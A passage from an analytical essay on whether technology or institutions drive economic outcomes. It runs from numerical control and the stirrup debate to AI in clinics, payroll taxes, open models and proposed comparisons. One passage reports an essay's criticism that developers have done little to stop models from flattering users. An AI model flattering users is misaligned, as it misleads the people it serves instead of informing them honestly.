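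Numerical control's later success is weak evidence that it was the better idea in 1949. Suppose record-playback starts with a performance score of 80 and numerical control with 70, and every $1 million of research adds 5. If numerical control gets $10 million and record-playback gets nothing, the scores become 120 and 80. A historian who compared only the finished machines would wrongly conclude that numerical control had been the better design from the start.

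### The stirrup and feudal landholding

The American historian Lynn White Jr. made a much bolder claim for technology in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), tracing feudalism in western Europe to the stirrup. A rider with stirrups could hold a lance under one arm and strike with the full weight of the horse. White argued that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel recognised this advantage in the early eighth century. Horses and armour were expensive, so Martel took land from the Church and granted it to men who would fight on horseback. In White's account, feudal landholding grew out of these grants.

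Rodney Hilton and Peter Sawyer replied in a 1963 review, "Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough". They questioned the evidence for when the Franks adopted the stirrup and how they fought with it. They also pointed out that other peoples had stirrups without developing the same institutions. The Anglo-Saxons, for example, rode to battle with stirrups but usually fought on foot.

White had anticipated the English example. He wrote that a new device "merely opens a door", a line Dafoe later quoted, and thought the English had failed to see what the stirrup made possible. If so, something besides the stirrup must explain why the Franks took advantage of it and the English did not. It might be existing ties between lords and followers, or a supply of land that a ruler could seize.

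The comparison shows that the stirrup was not enough to produce feudalism, but it may still have mattered where other conditions were right. To test that, historians would need to know whether land grants for cavalry increased soon after stirrups arrived in places that already had those conditions, and the dates are too uncertain to establish this.

### *Power and Progress*

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue from cases like these that new technology does not automatically make most people better off. In their view, wages rise if the technology makes workers more valuable to employers and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Powerful people decide which technologies to develop, guided by their interests and their ideas of progress, but unions, elections and laws can change those decisions.

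Medieval lords influenced which kind of mill people used. Lords and abbeys owned many of the water mills and charged people to use them, and in the fourteenth century the abbey of St Albans confiscated the hand-mills that townspeople used to avoid its fees. The abbey, acting as a feudal lord, was suppressing the technology that Marx associated with feudal lords.

Acemoglu and Johnson are most critical of automation that replaces people with little gain in output. If a machine does a worker's $50 job for $48, the company saves $2 and the worker loses $50 in wages. They recommend using tax changes, among other measures, to steer research towards tools that help workers do more.

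The main criticism is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will help workers. Numerical control, for example, replaced some machinists' skills, but Boustan and colleagues found that total employment rose in the American industries most exposed to it, as college graduates gained more jobs than less-educated workers lost. The gains were strongest in unionised jobs, while non-union employment fell. An official in 1950 would have struggled to predict these effects from the machine's design, especially since they seem to have depended on unions as well.

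Governments may also steer technology badly. The Air Force funded a machine that was too expensive for most factories. Acemoglu and Johnson can reply that governments already influence technology through taxes and military contracts, so the choice is between better and worse steering. That is a good reason to remove a tax that favours replacing people, but a weaker reason to let officials choose between designs.

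### Who steers AI?

Record-playback and numerical control were different machines, but the same language model can help an employee or do the job alone. The organisations that buy AI therefore make many of the decisions about replacing people. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, gives the example of an AI assistant for doctors. A clinic could use it to give each doctor more time with patients, or to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The essay argues that market incentives will decide which happens.

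Suppose a clinic employs five doctors at $200,000 a year each. If an insurer pays a fixed fee per visit, the clinic can save $800,000 a year by keeping only one. If the insurer instead requires at least 20 minutes with a doctor per visit, one doctor cannot see everyone, and the clinic has more reason to buy software that does the paperwork. The law can have a similar effect. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy but allowed licensed therapists to use it for administrative work.

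Developers still make important choices when they train a model. The essay criticizes them for working harder to give models access to email and the web than to stop them from flattering users, and attributes this to the wish to please customers. That is plausible, but flattery may also be harder to remove, so slow progress alone does not prove that developers lack the incentive to remove it.

Payroll taxes encourage employers to replace workers, so they also influence which products developers find worth selling. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective US tax rate was 25.5 to 33.5 per cent on labour, but about 5 per cent on software and equipment. Suppose one AI product replaces a worker who costs $50,000 in wages and $10,000 in payroll tax, while another helps the worker produce $55,000 more. The helpful product would be worth $5,000 more to the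 employer without the tax, but the tax makes the replacement worth $5,000 more, which gives developers a reason to work on that instead.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into a form that others can use. Writers want to be paid well for what they know, while distributors want to get it cheaply. Farrell and colleagues worry that a few companies own the models and could keep most of the gains. Earlier societies dealt with similar problems through libel law, peer review and deposit insurance, but only after long campaigns.

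They also argued that large models are not agents and that larger ones will not become agents. AI systems have since begun to bargain, write software and find security flaws on their own, which makes much of that claim outdated. The concern about ownership does not depend on that claim, and may be more serious if the models can act as well as provide information.

Models can also be open, meaning anyone can download and run them. The essay on Schneier's website points to Chinese developers, who give away smaller models that can run on older chips. American limits on chip exports probably contributed to these designs, which would be an example of law shaping technology. The essay also praises Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data, using public computers and hydropower.

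But private companies, including Meta in the United States and Mistral in France, have also released open models. Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models, perhaps because it had far less funding. It shows that a public body can build a different kind of model, but not that the same approach would work for the most capable models.

### Telling the two directions apart

Researchers can learn most about how technology and institutions affect each other when one of them changes for an unrelated reason. The trucking study used such a change in technology, and the study of the 1927 Mississippi flood used such a change in the supply of labour. Researchers can make similar comparisons for AI.

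| What researchers could compare | If technology matters more | If institutions matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics that use the same AI but are paid in different ways | Staffing changes in much the same way | Staffing falls mainly where payment rules reward it |
| Companies before and after a cut in payroll tax | They continue to buy the same kinds of AI | They buy more AI that helps staff and less that replaces them |
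| Public and private developers with similar budgets | Their models become alike | Their models remain different |
| Countries that get the same AI under different labour laws | Their labour laws become alike | Their laws, and the uses of AI, remain different |

Each comparison has weaknesses. A small country's payroll tax could change what its companies buy without changing what developers invent, because developers sell to the whole world. Public and private models could become alike because their developers copy each other. Timing can also mislead, since a legislature that expects a technology may change a law before the technology arrives.

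Institutions and technology can also shape each other in turn. A payment rule might encourage clinics to buy AI that replaces doctors, and once most doctors have gone, a rule requiring 20 minutes with one becomes very expensive to introduce. A researcher arriving at that stage would see only that the technology had made the rule impractical, unless records showed the earlier payment rules and purchases.

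Records of rejected designs would also help. Noble could reconstruct General Electric's choice because engineers described it decades later and some of the patents and trade articles survived. For AI, the equivalent records would be developers' research budgets, the projects they abandoned, and the reasons they gave at the time for abandoning them. Companies keep most of this private.
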